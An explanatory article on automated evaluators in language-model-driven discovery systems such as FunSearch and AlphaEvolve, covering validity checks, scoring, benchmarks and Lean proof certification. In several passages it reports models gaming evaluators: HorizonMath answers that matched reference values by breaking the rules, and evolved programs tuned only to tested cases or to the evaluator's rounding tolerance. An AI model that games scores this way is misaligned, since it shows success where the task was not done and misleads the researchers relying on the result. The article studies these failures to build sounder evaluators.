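# Automated evaluators in evolutionary and language-model-driven discovery of programs and scientific results

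## How a discovery system proposes, scores and keeps candidates

In evolutionary program search, a computer generates many candidate solutions to a problem, tests each one automatically, and builds new candidates from those that did well. In recent systems, large language models write the candidates. These systems have found new mathematical constructions, faster algorithms and savings in Google's data centres. Their results can only be as good as the automatic test, since every result has to pass it first.

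A *candidate* is a program, mathematical object or hypothesis that the system proposes and tests. The *generator* is the language model that writes new candidates, usually by editing earlier ones. The *evaluator* is the automatic procedure that accepts or rejects each candidate and gives it one or more numerical *scores*, which by convention are higher for better candidates. The *archive* is the stored set of earlier candidates, which the system draws on for its next attempt.

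### From random mutation to a language model

Evolutionary algorithms are decades older than language models. They keep a population of candidates, select some of the better ones, vary them by making small changes or combining two of them, score the offspring and repeat. Classically, the algorithm varies candidates at random, for example by flipping a bit, swapping two entries or adding a random number. This works tolerably on a list of numbers but badly on source code, because most random changes to a program stop it from running.

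A language model can edit a program without breaking it. In *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) describe its edits as aware of syntax and guided by the logic of the parent program and any advice from the user. One of their examples is the problem of connecting 50 points with as many edges as possible without forming triangles or cycles of length four. Ordinary local search adds and removes single edges until no change improves the graph. The newer method rewrites a short Python program that builds the graph. Each call to a language model takes vastly more computation than moving an edge, so the search can try far fewer candidates. Georgiev and colleagues suggest that it can still succeed because the best graph has a short description as code, while the countless mediocre graphs on which edge-by-edge search gets stuck may have none,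 so a search among programs favours orderly objects. They consider this explanation plausible but did not measure the effect.

### One turn of AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published its system AlphaEvolve in May 2025. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) gives the system's whole loop in six lines of code.

At the start of each turn, the system draws a parent program from the archive, plus several others as inspiration. The selection rule balances improving the best programs against keeping the archive varied. The system then assembles a prompt for the language model, containing the parent and the inspirations, each with its scores, and instructions on how to propose a change. Users can add equations, code snippets or whole papers. In an example from Novikov and colleagues, the program trains an image classifier. The prompt gives the parent's accuracy as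 0.862 and an earlier program's as 0.796, each above the corresponding code.

The generator replies with one or more edits, each quoting an exact passage of the parent and giving its replacement. For the image classifier, the reply replaces a three-block network with a six-block one and changes the optimiser, the routine that adjusts the network during training. In 2025, AlphaEvolve split this work between two Google models. Gemini 2.0 Flash, the faster model, produced most of the edits, and Gemini 2.0 Pro occasionally produced better ones.

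The system applies the edit to the parent to produce a child program, which the evaluator then runs. This step may take seconds or, for the most demanding tests, on the order of 100 hours of computing. Users can put quick tests first so that weak candidates never reach the longer ones. The system then stores the child and its scores in the archive, and may pick it as a parent in a later iteration. Many iterations run at the same time. One of the matrix multiplication programs resulted from 15 successive edits of this kind.

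The six lines do not retrain the language model, so the archive holds everything the search accumulates, and this reaches the model only through the prompt.

Before the first turn, the user places two comment lines in the code to mark the start and end of the block that the generator may rewrite. The code initially between them is the starting program, which must run but can be as crude as a function that returns a constant. Outside the markers, the user writes a function named `evaluate`, which runs the candidate and returns a dictionary of named numbers, such as an accuracy and an error measure. AlphaEvolve tries to raise all of them, so the user reverses the sign of any quantity that should fall. Google Cloud's *AlphaEvolve API reference* gives the example of a program's delay in milliseconds, which the user submits as a negative number.

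The mathematician Gergely Bérczi, who used AlphaEvolve on three problems in combinatorics, calls the fixed part the harness. In *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026), he writes that changing the marked block alters the search strategy, while changing the harness alters what the experiment means.

### A toy case: equal circles in a square

Bérczi introduces the loop with a classical puzzle. Place N circles of equal size in a square with sides of length 1, without overlaps, so that the circles are as large as possible. The candidate program returns only the N centres. The evaluator works out the largest radius that those centres allow:

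r = min(a, b/2)

Here a is the smallest distance from any centre to any side of the square, and b is the smallest distance between any two centres. The score is the radius r, since any larger radius would make some circle cross a side or overlap its neighbour.

The evaluator rejects malformed output before it computes r. This step is the *validity check*, which decides whether a candidate counts as a solution. The arithmetic for two circles is short enough to follow by hand.

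| Centres the program returns | a | b/2 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.25, 0.5) and (0.75, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0.25 | score 0.25 |
| (0.25, 0.25) and (0.75, 0.75) | 0.25 | 0.354 | score 0.25 |
| (0.3, 0.3) and (0.7, 0.7) | 0.3 | 0.283 | score 0.283 |
| (0.293, 0.293) and (0.707, 0.707) | 0.293 | 0.293 | score 0.293 |
| (0.5, 0.5) only | 0.5 | none | rejected |

The fourth row is the best possible answer for two circles, to three decimals. The second row scores no higher than the first because the sides of the square still limit the radius. But the third row is only a small shift from the second, which a system that kept only strict improvements would have discarded. In the last row, the program returns one centre instead of the required two. If the validity check did not count the centres, this program would score 0.5 and beat every valid candidate.

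The evaluator scores the program's centres regardless of how the program produced them. The marked block can hold a fixed list of coordinates or a randomised procedure that nudges circles about, and the same few lines score both. Google Cloud's beginners' tutorial for AlphaEvolve uses a similar puzzle, with 26 circles of differing sizes and the sum of their radii as the score. A packing with overlaps scores minus infinity, and the system passes a short explanation of the fault back to the generator. Early candidates in the tutorial reach totals of 0.8 to 1.0. Novikov and colleagues raised the best known total for a packing problem of this type from 2.6340 to 2.6358 in their research runs.

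When a score is this quick to compute, brute-force search is hard to beat, since it can try millions of packings in the time a language model takes to write one program. Georgiev and colleagues therefore use AlphaEvolve to evolve programs that search for packings. Each candidate program receives the best packing found so far and a fixed time, say 100 seconds, to improve on it. Its score is the score of the best packing it reaches. One slow call to the language model thus leads to millions of fast trials. The evolved search programs are difficult to interpret, but the final packing can be inspected as easily as any other.

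### FunSearch, AlphaEvolve and their results

AlphaEvolve grew out of FunSearch, which Google DeepMind published in December 2023. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, applied FunSearch to the cap set problem. The problem concerns a space that wraps around, whose points are all the lists of n entries in which each entry is 0, 1 or 2. A cap set is a collection of these points with no three on a line, and the goal is to find the largest. The researchers wrote a skeleton program that starts with an empty set and keeps adding whichever permitted point has the highest priority. The generator rewrote only the function that assigns priorities, starting from one that gave every point the same value. Each prompt showed it two earlier versions, sorted by score, and the first line of a third for it to complete.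 After about a million samples, the search found a function that builds a cap set of 512 points in eight dimensions, the largest then known. Because the result was a short program rather than a list of points, the researchers could read it and work out by hand why the set has its shape.

Novikov and colleagues set the two systems side by side:

| | FunSearch (2023) | AlphaEvolve (2025) |
|---|---|---|
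| What the generator rewrites | one function | a whole code file |
| Length of evolved code | up to 10–20 lines | up to hundreds of lines |
| Programming language | Python | any |
| Time to evaluate a candidate | at most 20 minutes on one processor | hours, in parallel, on specialised chips |
| Language-model samples | millions | thousands |
| Language models | small; larger ones gave no benefit | benefits from the strongest |
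| Content of the prompt | earlier solutions only | extensive context and feedback |
| Metrics | one | several at once |

The rows on samples and evaluation time are related, because a search that needs millions of candidates has time for only a quick test of each, whereas one that needs thousands can train a neural network for every score. The row on language models is less clear-cut, because how well a cheap model does depends on the problem. On one problem in analysis, Georgiev and colleagues compared a strong model with one that cost about a fifteenth as much per word of input and a thirtieth per word of output. The cheap model needed roughly twice as many calls but still cost less overall, and it beat the published bound for a few dollars. On a harder problem in finite geometry, it never found the most elaborate constructions.

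For their main test in mathematics, Novikov and colleagues chose over 50 problems in which the goal is to find an object that beats all known ones by some measure. AlphaEvolve started every run from a simple or random construction. It matched the best known result on about 75% of the problems and surpassed it on about 20%. Many of the matched records are probably already optimal, in which case matching them is the best possible result. The improvements varied widely in size. On one problem about distances between points, the record ratio moved from 12.890 to 12.889. At the other end, AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, which an exact check confirmed. The best general method had needed 49 since 1969. According to Google DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), a scheduling rule from the system had by then run in Google's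 data centres for more than a year and recovered on average 0.7% of the company's computing resources worldwide.

Since then AlphaEvolve has become a product. Google engineers regularly use it to design the company's next generation of AI chips. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), it also produced better rules for managing cache memory in two days, a job that had previously taken people months. On 9 July 2026, Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius (2026) announced in *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* that any Google Cloud customer could use the system, after a private preview that began in 2025. Among the early customers, the payments company Klarna doubled the throughput of one of its largest training pipelines after a three-week search through nearly 6,000 candidates, and FM Logistic shortened its warehouse routes by 10.4%. The announcement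 describes no failed projects, so it doesn't show how often customers get no useful result.

The commercial service keeps the division of labour from 2025. Google runs the language models, maintains the archive and assembles the prompts. Customers must write the evaluator because what counts as a good score depends on their business, according to Google Cloud's *Logical flow and architecture of the Cloud AlphaEvolve agent*. The customer's computer fetches each candidate, runs it and sends back the scores. According to the Google Cloud reference, an experiment can include from 2 to 100,000 programs, and the default generator has been Gemini 4 Argon since 26 October 2026.

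### Why the grading has to be automatic

Novikov and colleagues describe the automated evaluator as the system's key advantage but also a limitation, because it excludes tasks that need manual experiments. One reason these tasks are excluded is the number of candidates to evaluate. Bérczi's runs typically lasted 15 to 24 hours and produced more than 5,000 candidates each. A person who spent ten minutes on each candidate would need over 830 hours, or about twenty working weeks, to grade a single run, and the generator would be idle for most of that time.

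The other reason is that language models produce plausible errors. In FunSearch, Romera-Paredes and colleagues rely on the evaluator to keep these out of the archive, where later candidates would inherit them. They aim the method at problems that are "easy to evaluate" though hard to solve. This large class includes many scheduling, routing and packing problems, for which a computer can score a proposed answer quickly even when nobody knows a fast way to find the best one.

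Much of mathematics is still beyond what an evaluator can check. An evaluator can confirm that a particular object beats the record, but it cannot confirm a claim about infinitely many objects by running cases. In one of Bérczi's experiments, AlphaEvolve had to find a program that rebuilds a graph from a set of copies, each with one point missing. After about two days, it had a program that succeeded on all 1,420 test graphs. Bérczi published a conjecture based on this result and left the proof to mathematicians.

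A language model could in principle grade candidates where no formula can. AlphaEvolve already allows this for qualities that are hard to write into an `evaluate` function, such as a program's simplicity, but the model's grade supplements the results of an evaluator that has run the code.

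## What different kinds of evaluator can establish

In the puzzle of equal circles in a square, a higher score always means a better packing. Most problems are less tidy, and it helps to have separate symbols for three things that coincide in the puzzle. For a candidate x:

- V(x) is the validity check. It is 1 if the evaluator accepts x as a solution and 0 if it rejects x.
- S(x) is the score.
- Q(x) is the true goal, meaning how well x does what the people running the search want.

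Usually nobody can compute Q(x), or they would use it as the score. Bérczi's graph-rebuilding program got the highest possible S(x) by succeeding on all 1,420 test graphs, but its Q(x) depends on infinitely many untested graphs.

A validity check is *sound* if it accepts nothing wrong and *complete* if it rejects nothing right. If P is the property that the check should test, then:

- sound: every x with V(x) = 1 has the property P;
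- complete: every x with the property P has V(x) = 1.

A circle-packing check that doesn't count the circles is unsound, since it accepts one large circle when the puzzle requires two. A check that requires a gap of 0.001 between neighbouring circles is sound but incomplete. It never accepts an overlap, but it rejects the best packings, in which circles touch.

A check that accepts some wrong candidates (an unsound check) is usually worse than one that rejects some good ones (an incomplete check), because the search keeps whatever scores highest. If one wrong candidate in 5,000 passes with a high score, it may well become the parent of many other candidates and then the final result.

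### Five kinds of evaluator

An *exact checker* determines without error whether a precisely stated property holds. A *surrogate evaluator* approximates the result of another evaluator that takes more time or other resources to run. These and three other common kinds of evaluator differ in what a high score establishes.

| Evaluator | Example | What a high score establishes | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
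| Exact checker | a test for triangles in a graph | the candidate has the property as written | whether the written property is the intended one |
| Finite test set | 1,420 graphs to rebuild | the program is right on those cases | every other case |
| Physical measurement | a program's running time | it ran that fast on that machine | other machines, other inputs, repeat runs |
| Simulator | a computer model of a warehouse | the candidate does well under the model's rules | whatever the model leaves out |
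| Surrogate evaluator | a neural network that predicts whether a crystal is stable | the network predicts a good result | whether the expensive test would agree |

Results on a finite test set can sometimes put a statistical limit on how often a program fails. If Bérczi's 1,420 graphs had been a random sample that the search had never used, a perfect result would show, with 95% confidence, that the program fails on fewer than about 0.2% of graphs from the same source. That might be enough for an engineer, but it does not help a mathematician, because a single failing graph would make the theorem false.

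Li (2026), in *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research*, recommends publishing each claim together with the next stronger claim that the evidence does not support. When a neural network proposes a new material, the evidence supports the claim that a particular model favours it, but not yet the claim that the material works as predicted. If a robotic laboratory then makes the material, the evidence shows that the laboratory reached its target by its own criteria, but the material may still not be new or useful. Li thinks AI-assisted research tends to slide from the weaker claim to the stronger one. The paper is conceptual and does not measure how often this happens.

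### The gap between finding and checking

Wang, Motwani and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification*, say that a problem has a generator-verifier gap when solving it is much harder than checking an answer. They built the HorizonMath benchmark around this gap, with 113 mathematical problems, most of them unsolved.

One of the problems asks for three Latin squares of order 10, which are 10 × 10 grids where each of ten symbols appears once in every row and column. When any two of the squares are overlaid, the 100 cells must show all 100 ordered pairs of symbols. A computer can check the 60 rows and columns and the 300 pairs in a fraction of a second, but nobody knew whether three such squares exist when Wang and colleagues compiled the benchmark.

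The best model tested, GPT-5.6 Sol Max, solved 13 of the 113 problems. Seven of these were among the benchmark's ten calibration problems, which have known answers, and the other six had previously been unsolved.

HorizonMath can exactly check a Latin square or a construction that has to beat a published record. Other problems require a formula for a number that mathematicians can so far only compute numerically, such as the value of an integral. For these, the evaluator compares the formula with the known value to as many as 20 digits. This check is not sound, because different numbers can agree to that many digits. For example, e^(π√163) agrees with a whole number to about 30 significant digits but is not one. Wang and colleagues therefore treat a matching formula as a strong conjecture until someone proves it. Four of the six new solutions are formulas of this type, and specialists verified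 all six.

A numerical match also does not show that the answer is a formula. A program that computes the integral numerically will match perfectly, but it adds nothing to what mathematicians already had. The rules forbid this and similar shortcuts. Across eight models, Wang and colleagues counted 147 answers that matched the reference value but broke the rules, 50 of them from one model. In the notation above, these answers had a perfect S(x) and a Q(x) of zero. The benchmark uses a language model to detect such answers, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this model may miss some violations and reject some legitimate solutions.

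### An exact check on 48 multiplications

AlphaEvolve's method for multiplying 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers passed a stricter test. A method of this type forms R products. Each one multiplies a weighted sum of the entries of the first matrix, a, by a weighted sum of the entries of the second, b. Every entry c of the answer is then a weighted sum of the R products:

m_r = (Σ_i u_ri a_i) × (Σ_j v_rj b_j)

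c_k = Σ_r w_rk m_r

The indices i, j and k each run over the 16 entries of a matrix. The method is correct if its weights u, v and w satisfy

Σ_r u_ri v_rj w_rk = T_ijk for all i, j and k,

where T_ijk is 1 if the product a_i b_j belongs in c_k, and 0 otherwise. There are 16 × 16 × 16 = 4,096 of these equations. Mathematicians call the array T the matrix multiplication tensor, and a set of weights that satisfies every equation is a decomposition of T with rank R. The schoolbook method has rank 64, Strassen's method of 1969 has rank 49, and AlphaEvolve's has rank 48.

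The evolved programs searched for weights by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce the error in the equations. Gradient descent works with rounded decimals, so it typically ends with small errors. An evaluator that tolerated small errors would be unsound, because some tensors can be approximated arbitrarily closely with fewer products than any exact method needs. Novikov and colleagues therefore rounded every weight to the nearest integer or half-integer before checking. A computer can do arithmetic on such weights without error, so it can check whether the equations hold exactly.

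The rounding makes the check sound but incomplete, because it would break a correct method that needed a weight of 1/3. Novikov and colleagues reduced this problem by prompting the generator for programs that produce near-integer weights. One evolved program added a penalty that pushed the real and imaginary parts of the weights towards multiples of one half.

Each program's score combined the lowest rank it reached, which is the number of multiplications the method needs, with the fraction of random starts that reached that rank. Neither number measures speed. A method with fewer multiplications may run slower if it needs more additions or uses memory less efficiently, so a user who wants faster software still has to time the method.

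### A correct bound far from the true value

The rank matters more for large matrices. One can cut each matrix into a 4 × 4 grid of blocks and apply the same method recursively to multiply the blocks. For rank R, multiplying two n × n matrices then takes about n^(log₄ R) operations. The exponent is 2.807 for rank 49 and 2.792 for rank 48. The smallest exponent that any method can approach is called the *matrix multiplication exponent*, written ω.

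*Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues, August 2026) lowered the upper bound on ω to 2.371177, from the 2.371339 achieved with other techniques. It uses an earlier theorem that turns the search for a bound into a numerical optimisation problem with a long list of constraints. Any parameters that satisfy the constraints for some number Ω prove that ω ≤ Ω, even if they are not the best possible.

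Dupont and colleagues' version has nearly 7 million parameters. They first wrote an optimisation program that achieved about 60% of the improvement. AlphaEvolve then rewrote that program repeatedly and achieved the rest. Each new program ran for about five hours on one graphics processor, starting from the best parameters its parent had found, and the resulting bound was its score.

All of this used ordinary floating-point numbers, whose rounding errors could make a violated constraint look satisfied. Dupont and colleagues therefore certified the final answer by converting the parameters to fractions and recomputing every quantity using exact arithmetic. Logarithms are rarely fractions, so they replaced each one with a fraction slightly above or below it, whichever made the constraint harder to satisfy. This can weaken the bound but cannot make it false. The search could use a fast evaluator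 that was not quite sound because a sound one checked the final answer.

The August bound was correct but far from the true value. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) reports that OpenAI released a proof on 2 October that ω is at most 9/4, or 2.25, for matrices of complex numbers. Several mathematicians soon reproved or extended it. On 24 November OpenAI proved that ω is exactly 9/4. The August bound was therefore about 0.121 too high, some 750 times the improvement it had made. The kind of evaluator used in August could not have revealed this, because showing that no better bound exists takes a proof about every possible algorithm.

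### From many primes to all primes

Georgiev and colleagues went from a finite test set to a general proof for Kakeya sets in finite spaces. Each point in such a space is a list of d whole numbers from 0 to p − 1, where p is a prime and the arithmetic wraps around at p. A Kakeya set contains a complete line in every direction, and the goal is to build one with as few points as possible.

They ran each candidate program on many large primes and scored it by the average size of its sets, scaled to allow for the size of the space. This favours programs that follow a general rule. In three dimensions, one program's sets had

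p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8

points, for primes that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. For p = 5 this comes to 53 of the 125 points in the space. The evaluator had established the sizes only for the primes it tried.

Georgiev and colleagues then gave the program to Deep Think, a Google system for mathematical reasoning, which derived a formula for the size and a proof. The formula matched the sizes they had counted for several primes, which made the proof more credible, though a flawed proof can also arrive at a correct formula. To be certain in one case, they used another Google system, AlphaProof, to rewrite the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. That proof covers every prime of the right kind, including those the evaluator never tried.

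The procedure only partly carried over to higher dimensions. In four dimensions, Deep Think's proof used elliptic curves and gave the size only up to an error that grows like p^(3/2), so there was no exact prediction to compare with the counted sizes. The proof was also too hard for AlphaProof. Georgiev and colleagues checked it by hand, and did the same in five dimensions. So the certainty of the higher-dimensional results depends on careful human readers, as it does for most published mathematics.

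### What a proof checker certifies

A proof checker is an evaluator whose candidates are proofs. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. People used to write such proofs by hand, and Hales estimates that the one for the Kepler conjecture, about the densest packing of spheres, took roughly 20 person-years. In 2026 Anthropic's AI produced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

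When Lean accepts a proof, it certifies that a particular formal statement follows from particular axioms, but not that the statement means what mathematicians think it means. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives the example of stating Fermat's Last Theorem as "for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ". This statement is false because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so no proof of it would pass. A mistake that makes the statement too easy to prove is more dangerous for an automated search, because Lean will accept a correct proof of a statement other than the intended one.

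The largest test of these distinctions came on 20 November 2026, when the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the help of the company's AI, Claude. It runs to 17 million lines of Lean, far more than anyone could read. The statement takes one line. It concerns the zeta function ζ, which is closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers:

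Every zero of the Riemann zeta function ζ(s) other than −2, −4, −6, … has real part 1/2.

The statement would be false without the exception for −2, −4 and so on, since ζ(−2) = 0. It would be trivially true if ζ were wrongly defined as a function that is never zero. Alpöge's proof uses the statement and the definition from Mathlib, Lean's shared library, where specialists had already vetted them.

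The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof a day after its release. The communities confirmed that the statement was right, that the code compiled, that the theorem it proved was exactly Mathlib's, and that the proof was valid. To check that the theorem matched, they used two independent tools to compare Alpöge's theorem with a separate file containing only the statement. To check that the proof was valid, they exported the raw proof as plain data, so that no hidden code could interfere, and ran several independently written checkers on it. Two of these checkers have also been formally proved sound, taking set theory as given.

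*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026), which includes a log of one mathematician's checks, also has examples of incompleteness. Older versions of two checkers declined the proof because they did not support one of its constructions. Another checker reached its default step limit on 5 of the 175,187 files and accepted them once Sutherland raised the limit. Sutherland also confirmed that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. Without that check, a proof that assumed its conclusion as an extra axiom could pass.

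Alpöge's release also includes theorems about the related Dirichlet L-functions, which do not use Mathlib's ready-made statements. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines*, a web page that goes through the statements clause by clause, notes that two of them depend on a strict inequality. If the inequality also allowed equality, the statements would cover actual zeros with real part 0 and would be false. A person can still check twenty lines, but other statements are much longer. According to Xena, the formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the post's author had met nobody who claimed to have checked them all carefully.

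### Is everything an exact checker accepts a discovery?

HorizonMath takes its problems from the unsolved part of the literature, and Wang and colleagues infer that any correct solution from a model would be a sign of autonomous discovery. The general form of the argument has three premises:

1. The checker is sound.
2. The specification states the problem that people meant to solve.
3. The result is new.

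If all three hold, whatever the checker accepts is a discovery.

One objection to the first premise is that checkers are software and have bugs. Lean had one in 2026 that affected its soundness. But a false proof would have to get past every checker that people run on it, and for the Riemann hypothesis these included programs written by different people in different programming languages. The premise is therefore very secure for a proof that several checkers have accepted, but less secure for a search that relies on one evaluator written for that search.

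The second premise fails more often. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, of which 290 came with Lean code, by Xena's count. For about 38 of the 290, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. In one case it proves a corollary instead of the 1960 conjecture that the paper claims to settle. OpenAI had not claimed that the code always covered the main theorem, but a reader who saw only that it passed could easily have assumed so. The gap can also be small and harmless. OpenAI's formal proof that ω = 9/4 covers algorithms that add, subtract and multiply, whereas the paper also allows division. Maier notes that Strassen showed in 1973 that leaving out division does not change the exponent over infinite fields. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) reports that an outside group rebuilt 592 modules of the Lean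 code and that two checkers accepted them, which strengthens only the first premise.

A footnote by Novikov and colleagues raises a difficulty for both the second and third premises. Methods that multiply 4 × 4 matrices with fewer than 49 multiplications already existed, but they are not decompositions of the tensor T, so they cannot be applied to blocks of a larger matrix. The usual reason is that they assume ab = ba, which holds for numbers but not for blocks. Using 48 multiplications was therefore a new record for complex matrices if the problem is to find a method that also works on blocks, but not if it is only to multiply two small matrices of numbers with as few multiplications as possible. The evaluator accepts the same weights in either case, so the choice of problem was up to Novikov and colleagues. They had good reason to choose the one that requires methods to work on blocks,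 since its solutions extend to matrices of any size.

Novelty also comes in degrees, and an evaluator can at most compare a score with a record that someone has looked up. Georgiev and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve's four-dimensional Kakeya construction matched one in the literature, up to simple changes of variable, except within a three-dimensional part of the space, where the two were still similar. The researchers had not given AlphaEvolve the earlier paper. AlphaEvolve's construction improved at most the smaller terms of the known bound, which were not the focus of the earlier paper. People who knew that paper had to judge how much of the result was new.

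## How the score shapes what the system finds and learns

A score can affect later candidates in three ways. It determines which candidates stay in the archive and become parents. It appears in the prompt, often next to the candidate's output, so it can influence the generator's next edit. Some systems also use it to train the generator, adjusting the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

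### Graded scores and near misses

A pass/fail score gives every failure the same value, while a graded score ranks the failures too. With a pass/fail score, the archive has no basis for keeping one failure over another until the first success, so the search is close to blind guessing.

Georgiev and colleagues faced this choice in a puzzle about infinitely long cylinders of radius 1. Can seven of them all touch one another? An obvious score would count the touching pairs, with 21 as the target. They used a continuous score instead. Two such cylinders touch exactly when their axes are a distance of 2 apart, so AlphaEvolve had to minimise

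loss = Σ (2 − d_ij)²

where d_ij is the distance between the axes of cylinders i and j, and the sum runs over all pairs. Suppose 20 pairs touch and the last two axes are 2.5 apart. An edit that brings those axes to 2.1 and leaves the other distances alone cuts the loss from 0.25 to 0.01, whereas the count stays at 20. According to Georgiev and colleagues, the continuous score made the search faster and more successful. It reached a loss of about 10⁻²³ in two hours.

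A loss that small doesn't prove that an exact arrangement exists, although other mathematicians had already proved that one does for seven cylinders. With eight cylinders, the search never got the loss below 0.003. An arrangement of n cylinders has 4n − 6 free coordinates and must satisfy n(n − 1)/2 contact conditions. Seven cylinders give 22 coordinates and 21 conditions, but eight give 26 coordinates and 28 conditions. With more conditions than coordinates, an exact arrangement of eight is probably impossible, though the failed search doesn't prove it.

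A near miss may also be the best possible score. Georgiev and colleagues looked for sets of 2^(k−2) + 1 points, with no three on a line, in which no k points form a convex polygon. The loss was the number of convex k-sided polygons. For every k up to 8, AlphaEvolve found a set with only one such polygon, but never a set with none. For k = 6, mathematicians had already proved that any 17 such points include a convex hexagon, so one was the minimum. For k = 7 and k = 8 the question is open, so one may again be the minimum, or the search may have missed a set with none.

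Some goals are whole numbers, so a score that measures only the goal can't reflect smaller improvements. In AlphaEvolve's matrix search, for example, a method needs either 49 multiplications or 48. The second part of AlphaEvolve's score, the share of random starts that reached the best rank, does reflect smaller improvements. Suppose one program reaches rank 49 from 2 starts in 100, and an edited version does so from 10. The edited version scores higher, so it is more likely to become a parent. If the edit made the program better at finding low ranks in general, its descendants also have a better chance of reaching 48.

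Bérczi used partial credit to get his graph-rebuilding experiment started. The score is

S = w_deck s_deck + w_deg s_deg + w_E s_E

where s_deck is the share of cards (the copies with one point missing) that the program's graph reproduces, s_deg measures how well the number of edges at each point agrees with the cards, and s_E does the same for the total number of edges. Bérczi found the last two terms essential in the early generations, when matching cards were too rare to guide the search. But a wrong graph can have the right number of edges, so he made w_deck large enough that a better match on the cards always outweighs the other terms. For a graph with 20 points, one more matching card raises s_deck by 0.05, while the other terms can fall by at most w_deg + w_E. Weights of 0.96, 0.02 and 0.02 would satisfy the rule, since 0.05 × 0.96 = 0.048 is more than 0.04.

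### Scores in the prompt, and the use of several metrics

The generator can sometimes infer a lot about a problem from scores and earlier outputs. In one experiment, Georgiev and colleagues asked AlphaEvolve to maximise an unnamed function related to number theory, without telling it what the problem was. They also asked it to guess the general form of the solution from its previous best answer. The generator recognised that the Möbius function, a standard tool for studying prime numbers, was important and produced several natural constructions from it. The final score of 0.938 was still below the best known value.

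A score is more useful if the generator is also told what score is attainable. In one problem about finite planes with q² points, the goal was to find a set with a certain property that left out as many points as possible. Without hints, AlphaEvolve found sets that left out on the order of q log q points. Georgiev and colleagues then repeated the run, adding to the prompt only that a set could leave out about q^(3/2) points. AlphaEvolve immediately found sets that left out a fixed fraction of that number, and eventually matched it. For q = 10,201, q^(3/2) is about eleven times q log q.

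Novikov and colleagues report that even when they cared about only one metric, asking AlphaEvolve to optimise several often improved the result on that one. They suggest this may be because programs that do well on different metrics tend to have different structures. Including such programs as examples in the prompt would then lead the generator to produce more varied candidates, one of which may contain an approach that helps with the metric of interest.

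An alternative is to combine the metrics into one number. In an experiment on Latin squares, Bérczi gave a very low score to any program that broke the rules of the problem. For the other programs, one measure dominated the score and the rest mostly broke ties. A higher score then nearly always means progress on a quantity a mathematician can name. But a program that excels only on a secondary measure gets a low score, so the archive may lose the variety that Novikov and colleagues think is useful.

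### One construction or every size

Georgiev and colleagues used what they call search mode when they wanted a single record-breaking object, such as a circle packing. In this mode, each program searches for an improvement on the best construction so far. Early in a run, this favours programs that make large changes to a crude starting point. The record is then produced by a series of specialised programs, since those favoured later make fine adjustments that may be useless from a random start.

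This mode found 112 points on a 64 × 64 grid with no three forming an isosceles triangle. Earlier researchers had found 110 and suspected that 112 was possible, but had not reached it after months of trying. AlphaEvolve reached it in a few days, with advice about the likely symmetry of the solution. But the result covers only one grid size and, as with the packings, the programs behind it are hard to interpret.

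In generaliser mode, which produced the Kakeya sets, a program must work for any size n, and its score is an average over many sizes. One test was the old puzzle of how far a stack of n blocks can lean over the edge of a table. The answer, in block widths, is

½ (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n)

AlphaEvolve produced the correct general rule for stacking the blocks after one or two iterations. The puzzle is well known, so the language model may have partly remembered the answer, although Georgiev and colleagues disguised the question. To keep the stack from failing the stability test, the program also moved every block back by twice the evaluator's rounding tolerance, an adjustment specific to the evaluator rather than the puzzle.

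On a problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaEvolve was scored on fewer cases than its instructions covered. The task is to place rectangular tiles on an n × n grid so that every row and column has exactly one uncovered square, using as few tiles as possible. If n is a perfect square, the minimum is n + 2√n − 3. For n = 2025 that is 2,112 tiles, whereas an easy construction uses 4,048. The prompt specified a program that works for every n, but the evaluator tested only perfect squares. AlphaEvolve found programs that were optimal for perfect squares. Georgiev and colleagues tested one of them on all sizes, and its performance was inconsistent when n was not a perfect square.

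A run can score programs on many problem sizes and still show the generator only a few of the results. Georgiev and colleagues got more general programs when the prompt included the best solutions for small n only. They suggest that less data encourages more fundamental ideas. A likely reason is that brute force can solve small cases perfectly, which leaves a clean pattern to extend. The best known solutions for large n often contain irregularities that a generator might copy. This is an observation from several problems, so it is unclear how large the effect is or when it fails.

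A candidate with a perfect score across many cases may still not serve the purpose of the search. Bérczi (2026), in *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic*, looked for a function to show that a repeated simplification process in geometry always ends. The function gives each stage a rank. If the ranks keep falling and cannot fall forever, the process must stop. One evolved function had no violations on 71 test cases, but its ranks were continuous numbers, which can fall forever, as in 1, 1/2, 1/4, and so on. Bérczi then restricted the ranks to discrete steps, and a new search again found a function with no violations. After finding a counterexample to a conjecture based on that function, he extended the test set to 100 cases and evolved another function.

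### Training the generator during the search

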